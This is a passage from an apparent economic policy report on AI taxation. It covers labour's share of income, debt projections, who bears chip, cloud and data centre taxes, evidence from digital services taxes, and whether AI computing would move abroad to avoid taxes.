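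ITIF opposes an AI tax partly because it expects taxes on work to keep growing. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (Long, 2026) explains how ITIF arrived at the five-point fall in labour's share mentioned earlier.

Long's calculation starts with workers receiving 57% of national income and tax revenue at $4.7 trillion. Economic growth would raise revenue to about $4.9 trillion the next year. To cancel that increase at a 17% tax rate on labour income, workers' income would have to fall by about $1.2 trillion, or a little over 4% of GDP. Long lowers labour's share in whole percentage points, so it would fall to 52%. To keep revenue at $4.7 trillion for ten years, the share would have to fall to about 21%.

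Two of the model's simplifications roughly cancel out. The 17% rate comes from an OECD income tax series that appears to leave out payroll taxes. Including them would raise the rate to about 30%, which on its own would halve the fall needed in the first year, to about 2.4 points. But the model also assumes that income is untaxed once it moves from workers to owners. If owners paid 15% on it, then with both changes the government would lose 15 cents on each dollar that moved, close to Long's 17 cents.

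The growth assumption is more doubtful. A rise in revenue from $4.7 trillion to $4.9 trillion implies that the economy grows more than 4% a year, including inflation. RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* warns that cheap AI could lower prices so widely that GDP in dollars, and tax revenue with it, would fall even if the economy produced just as much.

Long's test is also too easy to pass. If revenue stayed at $4.7 trillion for ten years while the economy grew as the model assumes, revenue would fall from 17% of GDP to about 11%. The tax base would not have shrunk by ITIF's measure, but the government could not pay for pensions and health care with revenue at that level.

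The evidence so far is mixed. Michel finds that labour's share of net income is close to its long-run average of 69%. Net income excludes depreciation, the value equipment loses as it wears out, so it better reflects what owners gain. Long uses gross income, and the 57% starting point is at the bottom of the range for labour's share since the 1950s. ITIF attributes the decline in labour's share mainly to housing costs and self-employment rather than automation.

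### What the debt projections add

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines whether AI could repair the federal budget. The Congressional Budget Office expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. The paper adds faster productivity growth to that projection and varies who receives the extra income.

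| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Debt in 2056, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Budget office's projection | none | 175% |
| Everyone gains in proportion | 0.5 points | 136% |
| Only the richest fifth gain | 0.5 points | 126% |
| Only owners of capital in the richest fifth gain, and 6% fewer people work | 1 point | 126% |
| The same growth, with the gains taxed like the richest fifth's average income | 1 point | 81% |

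Debt still rises far above today's level in every row but the last. The fourth scenario has twice the growth of the third but leaves the same debt, because Dynan and colleagues assume an average tax rate of 15% on the owners' gains, compared with 25.9% on the richest households' income overall. Growth protects tax revenue as ITIF measures it, but a shift towards capital offsets about half of the benefit that growth could have had for the debt.

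Much of the improvement may not happen. In the first AI scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only two from higher revenue. Retired people's benefits would then fall behind workers' pay, and public services would shrink relative to the rest of the economy. Congress has usually prevented this. Another Brookings paper, *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, finds that the growth rate matters more to future deficits than anything else. According to Fortune (2026), the paper estimates that AI would reduce deficits by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but disruption from AI could cancel more than half of that.

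A shorter-term forecast supports the same conclusion. Economists at the Yale Budget Lab expect rapid AI growth to add up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, to federal revenue by 2030. They found that the gain would be about twice as large if capital and labour kept their 2026 shares of income, as quoted in TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026).

The two camps mainly disagree about the 15% tax rate. Dynan and colleagues assume that half of the owners' gains are normal returns on new investment, taxed at about 10%, and that the other half are rents and income from older assets, taxed at 28%. They then reduce the average from 19% to 15% to allow for evasion. By their estimate, the current system taxes rent about as heavily as a rich household's salary, which supports Michel's claim that taxing rent doesn't require a special tax.

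Cato would exempt the normal return on capital, because taxing it penalises people who save their wages. Gordon and Patel want to tax capital more in general. If AI's profits are mostly rent, both sides could agree on the corporate tax and argue mainly about its rate. If competition reduces AI's profits to the normal return, a system that exempts that return would collect little from capital even as workers' wages shrank.

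### Profits that come late or never appear

The main weakness of relying on profit taxes is timing. A company that spends all its operating profit on chips owes no cash-flow tax, however large that profit is. Korinek and Lockwood, writing for Brookings, see the same problem if AI systems come to run companies. In theory the government can wait, because it is owed a share of a growing business, but displaced workers need help sooner. Gordon and Patel concede that substantial revenue from taxing windfall profits could be years away.

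Companies can also book profits in low-tax countries. For this reason, Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes that governments coordinate a profit tax with higher rates on the most profitable firms.

The rest may become capital gains, the increase in the value of assets. The US taxes these only when the owner sells, at a top federal rate of 23.8%. A Tax Foundation article in Fortune (2026) relies on this tax to collect from AI investors "if, or when" they sell. Whether and when they sell both affect how much tax they owe. Suppose an investor's $100 of shares grows by 10% a year for 20 years, to $673.

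- If the government taxed the gain every year, the investor would end up with $434.
- If the investor sells after 20 years and pays the tax then, $536 is left.
- If the investor dies holding the shares, the heirs get all $673 and can sell immediately without paying income tax on the gain.

The estate tax may still apply to a large fortune, but it taxes all inherited wealth and doesn't replace the income tax on the gain. Founders benefit most because their shares cost them almost nothing. A founder who sells $1 billion of such stock can owe up to $238 million, but no income tax is due on the gain if the founder keeps the stock until death. Dynan and colleagues estimate that deferring the tax and the exemption at death together cut the effective rate on capital gains to about 9%, and their 28% rate on rent already reflects that reduction.

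Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel list several remedies, including a bill by Senator Wyden that would tax billionaires' gains on listed shares every year. For assets that are harder to value, owners would pay when they sell, plus an extra charge to remove the benefit of waiting. The Supreme Court has not settled whether Congress can tax gains before a sale, so the brief recommends a stronger corporate tax as a backup, because it taxes the company before the money reaches shareholders.

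Ending the exemption at death would be simpler because it would not require valuing anyone's shares every year. Dynan and colleagues cite the legal scholar Zachary Liscow's argument that this change, along with higher income and corporate tax rates, would avoid relying on untested constitutional theories. But a tax at death on a founder who is 40 today might not raise anything until the 2060s.

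## Who ends up paying

Supporters of taxes on chips and data centres expect rich companies to bear the cost. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff predict that Wyden's tax will fall mainly on the very large operators driving the construction boom. Albrecht predicts that a compute tax will raise costs for everyone who relies on computing, including drug companies, weather services and accounting firms. Either prediction can come true, depending on how easily buyers and sellers can respond to the tax, and that ease changes over time.

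### How a tax divides between buyers and sellers

Economists measure these responses with elasticities. If demand for computing has an elasticity of 1, buyers cut their purchases by 1% when the price rises by 1%. If supply has an elasticity of 3, sellers cut their output by 3% when the amount they keep falls by 1%.

Suppose a government taxes computing at 10% in a competitive market, and buyers bear a share *b* of the tax. They pay 10*b*% more, so with a demand elasticity of *D* they buy 10*bD*% less. Sellers keep 10(1 − *b*)% less, so with a supply elasticity of *S* they produce 10(1 − *b*)*S*% less. Purchases have to match sales, so the two cuts must be equal. Setting *bD* equal to (1 − *b*)*S* gives:

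*b* = *S*/(*S* + *D*)

If the elasticity of supply is 3 and the elasticity of demand is 1, buyers bear three-quarters of a 10% tax. The price they pay rises by 7.5%, sellers keep 2.5% less, and the quantity sold falls by 7.5%. This calculation is exact only for small taxes, but the side that finds it harder to change its plans pays more of the tax, whichever side sends the money to the government.

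### Sellers that set their own prices

The formula doesn't describe a dominant seller like NVIDIA, which can choose its price. Suppose the chipmaker in the $100 example sells 18 million chips at $30 each, and loses a million sales for every $1 it adds to the price. It makes each chip for $12, so its profit is $324 million. A $3 tax per chip raises that cost to $15.

- If it adds the whole $3 to the price, it sells 15 million chips and makes $270 million.
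- If it adds nothing, it sells 18 million chips and also makes $270 million.
- If it adds $1.50, it sells 16.5 million chips and makes about $272 million, which is the most it can make.

A seller with market power passes on half of a fixed tax per unit to buyers if each extra dollar on the price loses the same number of sales (straight-line demand) and each unit costs the same to make. The chipmaker's profit still falls by about $52 million, more than the $49.5 million the tax raises, and buyers pay about $25 million more for the chips they still buy.

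A different demand curve gives a different answer. If buyers cut purchases by 2% for every 1% rise in price, however high the price already is, the seller's most profitable price is always twice its cost. A $3 tax then raises the price by $6. So supporters of a chip tax can't show that NVIDIA would absorb it just by pointing to the company's market power and high margins.

A percentage tax gives a dominant seller less reason to raise its price, because the government takes part of any increase. In the straight-line example, a 10% tax on the sale price leads the chipmaker to charge about $30.67 and pay $3.07 in tax, so buyers bear only 22% of it. If chips cost nothing to make, the price wouldn't change, because the same price would bring in the most revenue with or without the tax. Hebous and colleagues cite a similar theoretical result for advertising platforms with negligible running costs,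 though it can fail when platforms compete.

OpenAI's direct costs, mainly from running its models, were about 61% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, so it would have more reason than a search engine to raise prices in response to a tax on its sales. In another economic model that Hebous and colleagues describe, a tax on one side of a platform shifts its business towards the untaxed side. An AI company taxed only on its chatbot advertisements might therefore show fewer of them and charge more for subscriptions.

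A tax on pure profit doesn't change the price that maximizes profit. The chipmaker does best by charging $30 whether it keeps all of the $324 million or 79% of it. For the same reason, a one-time levy on company shares gives the company no direct incentive to raise prices. Customers could still pay more later if investors built less because they expected another levy.

### When chip factories are full

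The case for a chip tax is strongest during a shortage. Suppose factories can make only 10 million chips this year, and $30 is the highest price at which all of them sell. The elasticity of supply is zero, so by the formula buyers pay none of the tax. If the seller raised the price to $33 to cover a $3 tax, some chips would go unsold. The seller does better to keep the price at $30 and receive $27 per chip after tax, still well above the $12 cost.

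This argument assumes that the seller already charges as much as buyers will pay. A seller with a waiting list may be charging less, perhaps to keep customers loyal, and could add the whole $3 to its price without losing a sale.

It also assumes that every buyer in the world faces the tax. Suppose only one country taxes chips, it buys 60% of them, and buyers everywhere respond to prices in the same way. The seller can sell more chips in other countries, but only by cutting its price. With a $3 tax, the price before tax falls by $1.80 worldwide. Buyers in the taxing country pay $1.20 more, and buyers elsewhere pay $1.80 less. An American chip tax could therefore make chips cheaper for foreign data centres.

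Some of the tax may also fall on the chip designer's suppliers. If fast memory is the scarce part, its makers can charge the designer a high price. A tax that makes each finished chip less profitable lowers what the designer will pay for memory, so the memory makers share the cost.

As companies build more factories, supply can respond and more of the burden moves to buyers. With a demand elasticity of 1, buyers bear $1.50 of the $3 tax when the supply elasticity is 1, and $2.40 when it is 4. Investors won't pay for another factory unless they expect the price to cover the tax as well as a normal return, so the tax discourages new factories and makes future chips scarcer. A tax that takes NVIDIA's shortage profits this year could therefore raise the price of computing five years from now.

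Albrecht adds that workers could also pay. Investors who can put their money elsewhere will accept lower returns only on computing equipment they have already bought, so they will buy less in future. With less equipment, workers are less productive and their wages fall. The argument is sound for the normal return on new investment, but it doesn't apply to rent. Some workers whom AI would otherwise replace could still gain from a tax, which is why Korinek and Stiglitz see a case for taxing labour-replacing machines.

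### A 5% cloud tax in the $100 example

In the example, the model company pays the cloud provider $60 for computing, so a 5% tax on the cloud provider's sales is $3. The table shows the effect if nobody buys less.

| Pass-through | Price of computing | Cloud provider's profit | Model company's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 | $7 | $5 |
| Half | $61.50 | $8.50 | $6.50 |
| Full | $63 | $10 | $8 |

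(The tax is a percentage, so it rises slightly with the price. Full pass-through would really take a price of $63.16.)

If a profitable company passes on the full cost of a tax aimed at it, the burden falls on a model company that is losing money. The model company could then raise its own price. If it passed on half of its extra $3 cost, its customer would pay $101.50 instead of $100 and might in turn charge its own clients more.

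Contracts can delay price increases caused by a new tax. A cloud provider that has promised Anthropic a fixed price for several years can't raise it until the contract ends, unless the contract lets it add new taxes. It can raise the price of short-term computing immediately.

The tax can also fall on suppliers. Suppose competition leaves cloud providers with only a normal return. They can't absorb the $3 for long, but they can offer less for chips. If the supply of chips is fixed and every large buyer owes the tax, the price of the chips falls from $30 to $27, and the chipmaker ends up paying the tax on cloud computing.

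### Sales taxes as a share of profit

The $3 tax is 30% of the cloud provider's $10 profit if it can't raise its price. If the provider earned only $3 on the same $60 of sales, the tax would take all of it. The share of profit taken is the tax rate divided by the profit margin, so a 4% tax takes 40% of profit at a 10% margin and 200% at a 2% margin, the range that Lautz and colleagues give. If the company passes on half of the tax, these shares roughly halve.

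Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*, applied this to Wyden's plan. He assumed a rate of 3%, since the plan specifies only "low single-digit", and added the tax to calculations by the Tax Foundation's Walczak in *State Taxation of Data Centers*. Walczak modelled an independent $1 billion data centre with yearly revenue of $220 million and a pretax profit of $33 million, or 15% of revenue. Once the data centre is established, existing taxes take between 24% of its profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, and 80% in Santa Clara County, California.

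A 3% tax adds $6.6 million, or 20% of profit, at each of Walczak's 12 sites. The total tax ranges from 44% of profit in Charlotte to 100% in Santa Clara County, with Elk Grove, Illinois, second highest at about 92%. When Michel lowered the assumed profit margin to 10%, the total exceeded 100% of profit at four of the 12 sites and 90% at eight.

Santa Clara is the only one of the 12 sites that charges sales tax on data centre equipment, which costs the model data centre $12 million a year. The 100% figure also leaves out the deduction that businesses can usually take for local taxes, because Walczak assumes the same $4.2 million of federal and other states' corporate tax at every site. If the data centre could deduct both its California taxes and the new levy, only about $4.3 million of profit would be subject to the 21% federal tax. Its total tax would then be about 90% of profit, before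 any corporate tax owed to other states.

Wyden's relief for older assets could lower the levy further. Servers account for about $581 million of the model data centre's $1 billion cost. If everything else predated 2024, the levy would fall by about 42%, to $3.8 million. The plan's exemption for small local operators might remove the levy altogether, though the plan doesn't define "small".

The most important assumption in Michel's calculation is that prices stay the same. The operator could pass on the whole tax by raising its prices by only about 3.1%. An existing data centre might keep running without an increase, because its owner has already paid for the building. But nobody would build a new one that earned nothing after tax, so capacity would stop growing and prices would eventually rise. In the long run, customers are more likely than the operator to pay most of the tax.

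The Senate Finance Committee's announcement of Wyden's draft bill, seven weeks after Michel's article, gives no rate and doesn't address the calculation. The earlier claim that the tax will fall mainly on the giants is partly right, since they do most of the building and would send the government most of the money. But Michel is right that a revenue tax is heaviest on companies with low margins. If prices didn't change, a 3% tax would take about 8% of the operating profit of Amazon's or Google's cloud division, compared with 20% for Walczak's data centre.

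Walczak finds that five of the states he covers already tax data centres' revenue. In Quincy, Washington, the model data centre would owe $4.6 million a year, or 2.1% of its revenue, yet data centres have clustered there. Quincy's cheap hydroelectric power gives operators a reason to accept the tax, though.

### Taxes on top of taxes

A tax on sales can apply to the same money several times. Suppose each firm in the example owes 3% of its sales and passes the cost on in full. The price of the chips rises from $30 to $30.93. The cloud provider has to cover the more expensive chips as well as its own tax, so it raises its price from $60 to $62.81. The model company then raises its price from $100 to $105.99, so the customer pays nearly 6% more because of a 3% tax. A company that designed its own chips, ran its own data centres and sold its own models would owe tax only on the final sale, and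 would need to charge only $103.09.

Different governments could unintentionally tax the same chain several times. In the example, a 10% chip tariff would take $3, Virginia's electricity tax about 50 cents, a 3% version of Wyden's tax $1.80 and Casar's tax $3. Together they would take $8.30, or 36% of the $23 that the whole chain earns after subtracting the model company's loss. A value-added tax avoids this through its credits.

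Albrecht compares a compute tax to a 10% tariff on car parts that compounds into a 30% tax on the finished car. A single tax on chips can't compound like that if firms pass on only the tax. In the example, a 10% tax on $30 of chips adds $3, or 3% of the $100 final price. If each firm also added its usual percentage markup, the cloud provider, which charges twice what it pays for chips, would raise the price of computing by $6, and the final price would rise by $10 after the model company's markup. That is still only 10%, and a rival that added just the $3 would win the business. To reach 30%, governments would have to tax the same parts repeatedly.

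### What happened after digital services taxes

Digital services taxes are the closest governments have come to taxing model revenue. Hebous and colleagues list the surcharges that Google adds to advertising bills to cover these taxes or "regulatory operating costs". The surcharge equals the tax rate in Austria (5%), Britain (2%) and Spain (3%). In France and Italy, where the tax is 3%, Google adds 2% and 2.5% respectively.

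A company can add a tax to its customers' bills as a surcharge and still bear the tax itself. Google sells much of its advertising by auction, so an advertiser willing to spend €1.05 on a click can respond to a 5% surcharge by lowering its bid to €1. If every advertiser did this, Google would bear the tax.

In response to France's digital services tax, Amazon raised the fees it charges independent sellers on its French site, including sellers based abroad, and predicted that many would pass the cost on to shoppers (Tax Notes). It also passed Britain's tax on to sellers, according to Bunn in *Who will Ultimately Pay the Digital Services Tax in the UK?* Apple added the taxes to the prices of apps and in-app purchases, while Facebook held off, apparently to win political goodwill (Michel, *Foreign Digital Services Taxes Are Bad, but the Alternatives Are Worse*). Companies may also have political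 reasons for adding a visible surcharge, since customers can see which government to blame.

The most cited estimate of who pays is a forecast the accounting firm Deloitte made before France's tax took effect. Deloitte predicted that consumers would bear 55% of the tax, businesses using the platforms 40%, and the large internet companies 5%.

Later research used actual prices. Muddasani and Langenmayr (2025), in *Navigating the Amazon*, compared Amazon's fees for storing and delivering sellers' goods in Britain, France, Italy and Spain with the prices of individual products. They found that Amazon raised its fees by about half the tax on average, and that sellers passed most of the increase on to shoppers. In the revised version (Langenmayr and Muddasani, 2026), the fees rose by roughly the full tax in most countries. The two results are not strictly comparable, because one is an average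 and the other describes most countries, but such a large change is a reason not to rely on a precise figure. In both versions, Amazon bears only a small part of the tax.

Tsai (2021), in *Incidence of Platform Fees*, found that shoppers paid a smaller share, about 45%, of two increases in Amazon's fees, and sellers bore the rest. The increases affected only some products, so she compared how the prices of affected and unaffected products changed. The shoppers' share was probably lower partly because sellers facing a higher fee had to compete with sellers who didn't. A digital services tax raises fees across the whole site, so every seller can raise prices together.

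A tax on every model company would be easier to pass on to customers than one that exempted companies below a revenue threshold or businesses that run open-weight models themselves. If customers can switch to an untaxed model, taxed companies can't raise their prices as much.

Hebous and colleagues looked at trade instead of prices. Using data for 2005 to 2023, they compared imports of digital services with imports of other services in countries that did and didn't adopt digital services taxes. Digital imports fell in the countries that adopted the taxes, relative to the others. If the foreign companies had paid the whole tax out of their profits, customers would have had no reason to buy less. Hebous and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't measure how the burden was shared, and a fall in recorded imports could also reflect changes in where companies book their sales.

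The studies of Amazon all find that shoppers and sellers bear most of the cost they measure. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* treats the question of who pays as unresolved, which is fair for the exact split. European customers probably pay much of the cost of digital services taxes, which American officials attack as levies on American companies.

Model companies differ from Amazon in two ways that affect whether they pass on a tax. Their running costs are high, which gives them a reason to pass it on. But a business that uses a model through software can often switch to a rival's model more easily than a shopkeeper can leave Amazon, so it is riskier for one model company to raise prices alone.

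### Chips, cloud computing and electricity

Past tariffs offer some guidance on who would pay a tax on chips. The economists Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein found that American buyers paid nearly all of the tariffs the United States imposed in 2018, because most foreign sellers barely lowered their prices. Foreign steelmakers were an exception and later cut their prices substantially. Steel mills are expensive to build and to leave idle, so their owners have reason to accept a lower price. Chip factories are similar, but a chipmaker with a queue of customers has much less reason to cut its prices than a steelmaker with spare capacity.

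The American tariff on advanced chips is too narrow to show who ends up paying taxes on AI. No government taxes tokens or has imposed a general tax that AI companies pay in shares, so predictions about who would bear those taxes rest on theory and comparisons with other industries.

Chicago's tax on cloud computing is a better test because its rate has risen steeply. The customer owes the tax on top of the price, so the provider bears part of it only if it cuts its pre-tax price. A company with one national price list has little reason to cut prices for a single city. Chicago's businesses therefore probably bear almost all of the tax, as the formula predicts when sellers can easily sell elsewhere.

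Virginia's electricity tax is too new to have produced much evidence. It also equals only about 0.8% of the illustrative data centre's revenue, so any price increase it caused would be hard to detect when computing prices are moving for many other reasons.

Households can also end up paying for data centres' electricity costs. Faivre and Cen explain that a utility builds capacity for the demand it expects. If a data centre uses less than planned, regulators may let the utility recover the cost from other customers, whose bills rise even if they use no more power. To prevent this, Ohio, like Virginia, now has minimum charges for large data centres, which in Ohio last for up to 12 years. A tax on electricity use wouldn't protect households in the same way, because a data centre that used less power than planned would owe less tax.

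## Whether computing and AI services can move abroad

Buyers and sellers escape more of a country's taxes if they can take their business elsewhere. An AI company can build its next data centre abroad, train its models there, or use foreign machines to answer domestic customers' requests. Its customers can switch to a foreign model or run an open-weight model on their own machines.

Moving computing abroad can avoid taxes on electricity, installed chips and data centres' receipts, because these are origin taxes, charged where the machines are. It does not avoid a destination tax on what domestic customers pay for AI, which applies wherever the machines are.

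| Response | Tax on domestic data centres | Tax on sales to domestic customers |
|---|---|---|
| Build the next data centre abroad | No longer applies | Still applies to domestic sales |
| Train a model abroad | Doesn't apply to the training | Applies to domestic sales of the finished model |
| Serve domestic customers from abroad | No longer applies | Applies if the seller registers |
| Switch to a foreign company's model | Applies only if the model runs in the country | Applies if the seller registers |
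| Run an open-weight model on one's own machines | Applies only if they are in a large domestic data centre | Doesn't apply without a special rule |

A destination tax also exempts exports. If a data centre in Virginia processes a question from a user in Brazil, an American electricity tax adds to the cost, but a tax on American customers doesn't. Mona Sloane and Ekkehard Ernst, in Equitable Growth's *Tackling AI, taxation, and the fair distribution of AI's benefits*, call AI services "slippery" because companies can easily trade them across borders. That ease of trade is a bigger problem for a country that taxes machines than for one that can collect tax from sellers.

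### When it pays to build abroad

The example data centre used earlier draws 100 megawatts, cost $1 billion to build, holds $3 billion of equipment that lasts five years, and earns $1.2 billion a year. Suppose its owner is deciding where to build another.

- Power costs 8.5 cents per kilowatt-hour at home, about what American industry pays, and 5 cents abroad. The foreign site saves $30.7 million a year.
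- The foreign building costs 20% more. Spread over 20 years at an 8% return, the extra $200 million comes to $20.4 million a year.
- Investors want one extra percentage point of return for the risk of building abroad. On about $2.5 billion of capital, this costs $25 million a year.

The foreign site therefore costs $14.7 million a year more. Building abroad becomes cheaper once taxes at home exceed that amount, which is 1.2% of receipts or 1.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. If foreign power costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour instead and investors want two extra percentage points of return, the gap grows to about $57 million, or 4.8% of receipts.

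| Tax at home | Yearly cost | Worth moving if the gap is $14.7 million? | Worth moving if the gap is $57 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas, 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $8.8 million | No | No |
| Salinas plus Virginia's 1.1 cents | $18.4 million | Yes | No |
| Wyden, at an assumed 2% of receipts | $24 million | Yes | No |
| Wyden, at an assumed 3% of receipts | $36 million | Yes | No |
| 10% tax on chips and other equipment | $60 million | Yes | Yes |

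The table assumes that the operator bears the whole tax and that the foreign country has no similar one. The equipment tax gives operators the strongest incentive to build abroad because equipment is their largest cost. An American tariff would make a server more expensive in Ohio but not in Ontario, and it would not apply when Americans use AI services run on servers in Ontario.

An existing data centre is much harder to move. Its owner has already paid for the building and would have to spend $1.2 billion on a new one abroad. Under the first set of assumptions, replacing it would be profitable only if taxes at home exceeded about 9.7% of receipts. Even then, the owner would probably wait until the chips wore out before moving.

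Delay can matter more than any of these taxes. If the data centre earns a 30% margin, opening six months late costs the owner $180 million in profit, as much as a 3% receipts tax costs over five years. A company will therefore choose a taxed site with power available over an untaxed site with a long wait. Delay also puts a country whose grid is full at a disadvantage. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* counts more than 100 American communities with moratoriums on data centres, and these could send more construction elsewhere than a 1-cent electricity tax would.

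### What states have learned

The best evidence on how location responds to tax comes from American states, because companies can move between them without an export licence or having to deal with a foreign legal system. In 2022, Georgia's evaluators had no usable records of who had claimed the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres. They used a Virginia study's assumption that the exemption was responsible for 90% of construction.

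*Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025) used state records on 34 data centres that had claimed or applied for Georgia's tax exemption, along with a database of data centres in all 50 states. Its statistical model, which allows for competing exemptions in neighbouring states, attributes only 30% of construction to the exemption and implies that the other 70% would have happened anyway.

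The exemption cost the state $474.2 million in fiscal 2025, according to the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), which summarises the study. The extra construction and operations brought in $41.5 million of other state tax. Without the exemption, Georgia would have collected about $332 million from the 70% that would have come anyway and lost the $41.5 million, leaving it roughly $290 million better off. This estimate excludes local taxes and the wages of people who built or ran the other 30%.

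But 30% is a large response. *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026) estimates that losing an exemption raises costs by more than 7%. The Tax Foundation similarly calculates that a $1 billion data centre in California, which taxes the equipment, would owe $72.6 million of sales tax in its first year. If a 7% increase in cost drives away 30% of construction, each 1% increase drives away about 4%.

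Timothy Bartik, an economist who studies business incentives, found a weaker effect across industries. AIER's *Plan of Record*, a summer research project, gives his central estimate that incentives change about 12% of location decisions, with a range of 2% to 25%. Data centres may respond more because they employ few people and buy a lot of taxable equipment.

The type of data centre also matters. In research published by Brookings, Dany Bahar and Greg Wright distinguish hyperscale sites, which the largest cloud and AI companies build for themselves, from colocation sites, whose owners rent space to other firms. State incentives equal about 2% of construction investment in counties with hyperscale sites and 62% in counties with colocation sites. Bahar and Wright say power, land and fibre determine where hyperscale sites go. A 2% difference could still decide between two otherwise similar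 counties, but it is unlikely to make up for a lack of power.

People in the industry describe a stronger response to tax. George Mason University (2022) reported that industry experts expected many developers to drop Virginia if it ended its exemption. The Uptime Institute (2026) also calls tax incentives a key factor in where large American operators build. According to News-Press NOW, data centre companies unanimously told Virginia's auditors that losing the exemption would hurt the state, though they had an interest in saying so. George Mason University's point that some operators plan 20 years ahead is more persuasive, because an exemption that expires in 2035 covers less than half of that period.

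Northern Virginia's lead has other causes too. The region has 13% of the world's reported data centre capacity, according to the Cooper Center's *JLARC Report*, which lists a strong fibre network among the reasons. Operators want to be near one another's networks, so the area becomes more useful to them as more arrive.

States are now testing the industry's warnings. By March 2026, more than a dozen were curtailing or rewriting their exemptions (Moore 2026, *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks*). Washington ended its exemption for replacement servers in July, and its governor wants to end its last exemption for new data centres (Robinson 2026, *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*). As more states do this, companies have fewer untaxed states to move to, and a federal tax would apply in every state. Georgia's 30% therefore probably overstates how much construction a federal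 tax of similar size would drive out of the United States.

### The Gulf, Canada and Asia

Lautz and colleagues object that neither Wyden's plan nor Warner's covers investment outside the United States, so both could drive data centres overseas. The objection is stronger against Wyden's receipts tax, which would add a cost that foreign sites don't have. Warner's bill would remove an advantage that AI data centres at home have over an American company's foreign ones, because American law already denies bonus depreciation for equipment used mainly abroad.

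Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute warns that blocking data centres would send the business overseas, along with its jobs and tax revenue. He also wants states to end their subsidies, because demand is so strong that companies will build without them. The two claims are consistent, since a ban stops projects that could easily go ahead without a tax break. But if demand is strong enough for companies to build without a 6% or 7% exemption, they could probably still build under a small new tax.

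ITIF says that Brazil and Mexico are the newest destinations for AI firms put off by resistance in the United States, and that the United Arab Emirates has long wanted to become a hub. In 2025, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, on a campus planned for five gigawatts. Cheap energy, state money and nearby customers attracted the project before any American AI tax existed.

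American export controls limit how quickly the Gulf can add computing capacity. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's best chips. At the illustrative data centre's power use per chip, 35,000 chips need about 58 megawatts, or little more than 1% of the planned Abu Dhabi campus's power capacity. Washington can therefore slow a move to the Gulf by withholding licences, whatever the tax rates are.

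Canada needs no such licence and is close to American customers, so it is the more likely destination for computing that moves to avoid an American tax, but limits on power connections could restrict the move. In 2025, Alberta's grid operator capped new connections for large users at 1,200 megawatts until 2028, enough for 12 of the illustrative data centres. By comparison, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff estimated the largest operators' data centre spending this year at roughly $700 billion, enough for about 175 data centres at $4 billion each. Quebec requires government approval for new users that need more than 5 megawatts. Alberta also plans a 2% levy on computer hardware in large data centres that connect to its grid, although operators can credit it against provincial corporate tax.

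The clearest case of data centre construction moving across a border is from Singapore to Malaysia. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much power and land, and resumed in 2022. Developers went to Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia, which had almost no data centres in 2021 and more than a gigawatt built or planned by 2024. This shows that companies will serve a rich market from a neighbouring country when they can't build in the market itself, but a freeze on permits is much harsher than a tax, so a 3% levy might not have the same effect.

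Wyden's staff have not decided how to treat foreign data centres that serve Americans. They suggest considering how far non-tax barriers, such as America's lead in infrastructure, would prevent avoidance. But they would tax data centres in space on their services to American customers. If an operator claimed that its satellite was a foreign asset, a withholding tax would apply to Americans' payments for using it.

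Congress could apply the same withholding tax to payments to a data centre in Ontario. The United States already charges an excise tax of up to 4% on premiums that Americans pay to foreign insurers, though some treaties waive it. But a withholding tax has to be taken out of a payment, and if Google answered Americans' questions from its own data centre in Finland, no American would make a separate payment for the computing.

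### Training abroad

Training is the easiest work to move because no customer is waiting for an answer. A finished model with a trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte at one byte per parameter, and a fast commercial connection can send it abroad in under 15 minutes without a customs inspection.

Companies can also move training data abroad. In 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train models on NVIDIA chips in rented servers there. They were avoiding export controls that kept the best chips out of China, a much stronger motive than saving a few per cent in tax.

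An electricity tax gives companies little reason to move training. A three-month run that fills the illustrative data centre uses about 218 million kilowatt-hours, so Virginia's tax adds $2.4 million to computing worth $300 million. A company might still schedule some runs at foreign data centres it already owns, since it wouldn't have to build anything. It would have to weigh the tax saving against the risk of the model being stolen, because a rival needs only a copy of the model's files to run it.

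A destination tax gives companies no reason to train abroad, because it applies to sales of the finished model wherever they trained it. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that high taxes might persuade AI companies to relocate, as research shows that innovative firms and inventors move to places with lower taxes. But a company that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Toronto would still owe an American token tax on its American customers.

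### Serving customers from another country

A million tokens of chatbot text take up only about four megabytes, so sending a conversation abroad costs almost nothing. Distance adds some delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal taking the shortest route would need about 8 milliseconds to go from Washington to Montreal and back, and about 115 to Abu Dhabi and back. Real cables take longer routes, which adds to the delay.

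Chatbots often take several tenths of a second to start answering, so few people would notice if the server were in Canada, and many would accept the delay from one in the Gulf. Delay matters more for voice conversations and for AI agents that send many requests one after another. Sending 200 such requests to Abu Dhabi would add at least 23 seconds.

Data rules keep some computing and AI work from moving abroad. European law restricts sending personal data to countries without adequate protection, and American agencies require much of their sensitive data to stay in the United States. Banks and hospitals often write similar conditions into contracts. These rules don't cover work such as planning a household's holiday or writing most companies' marketing copy.

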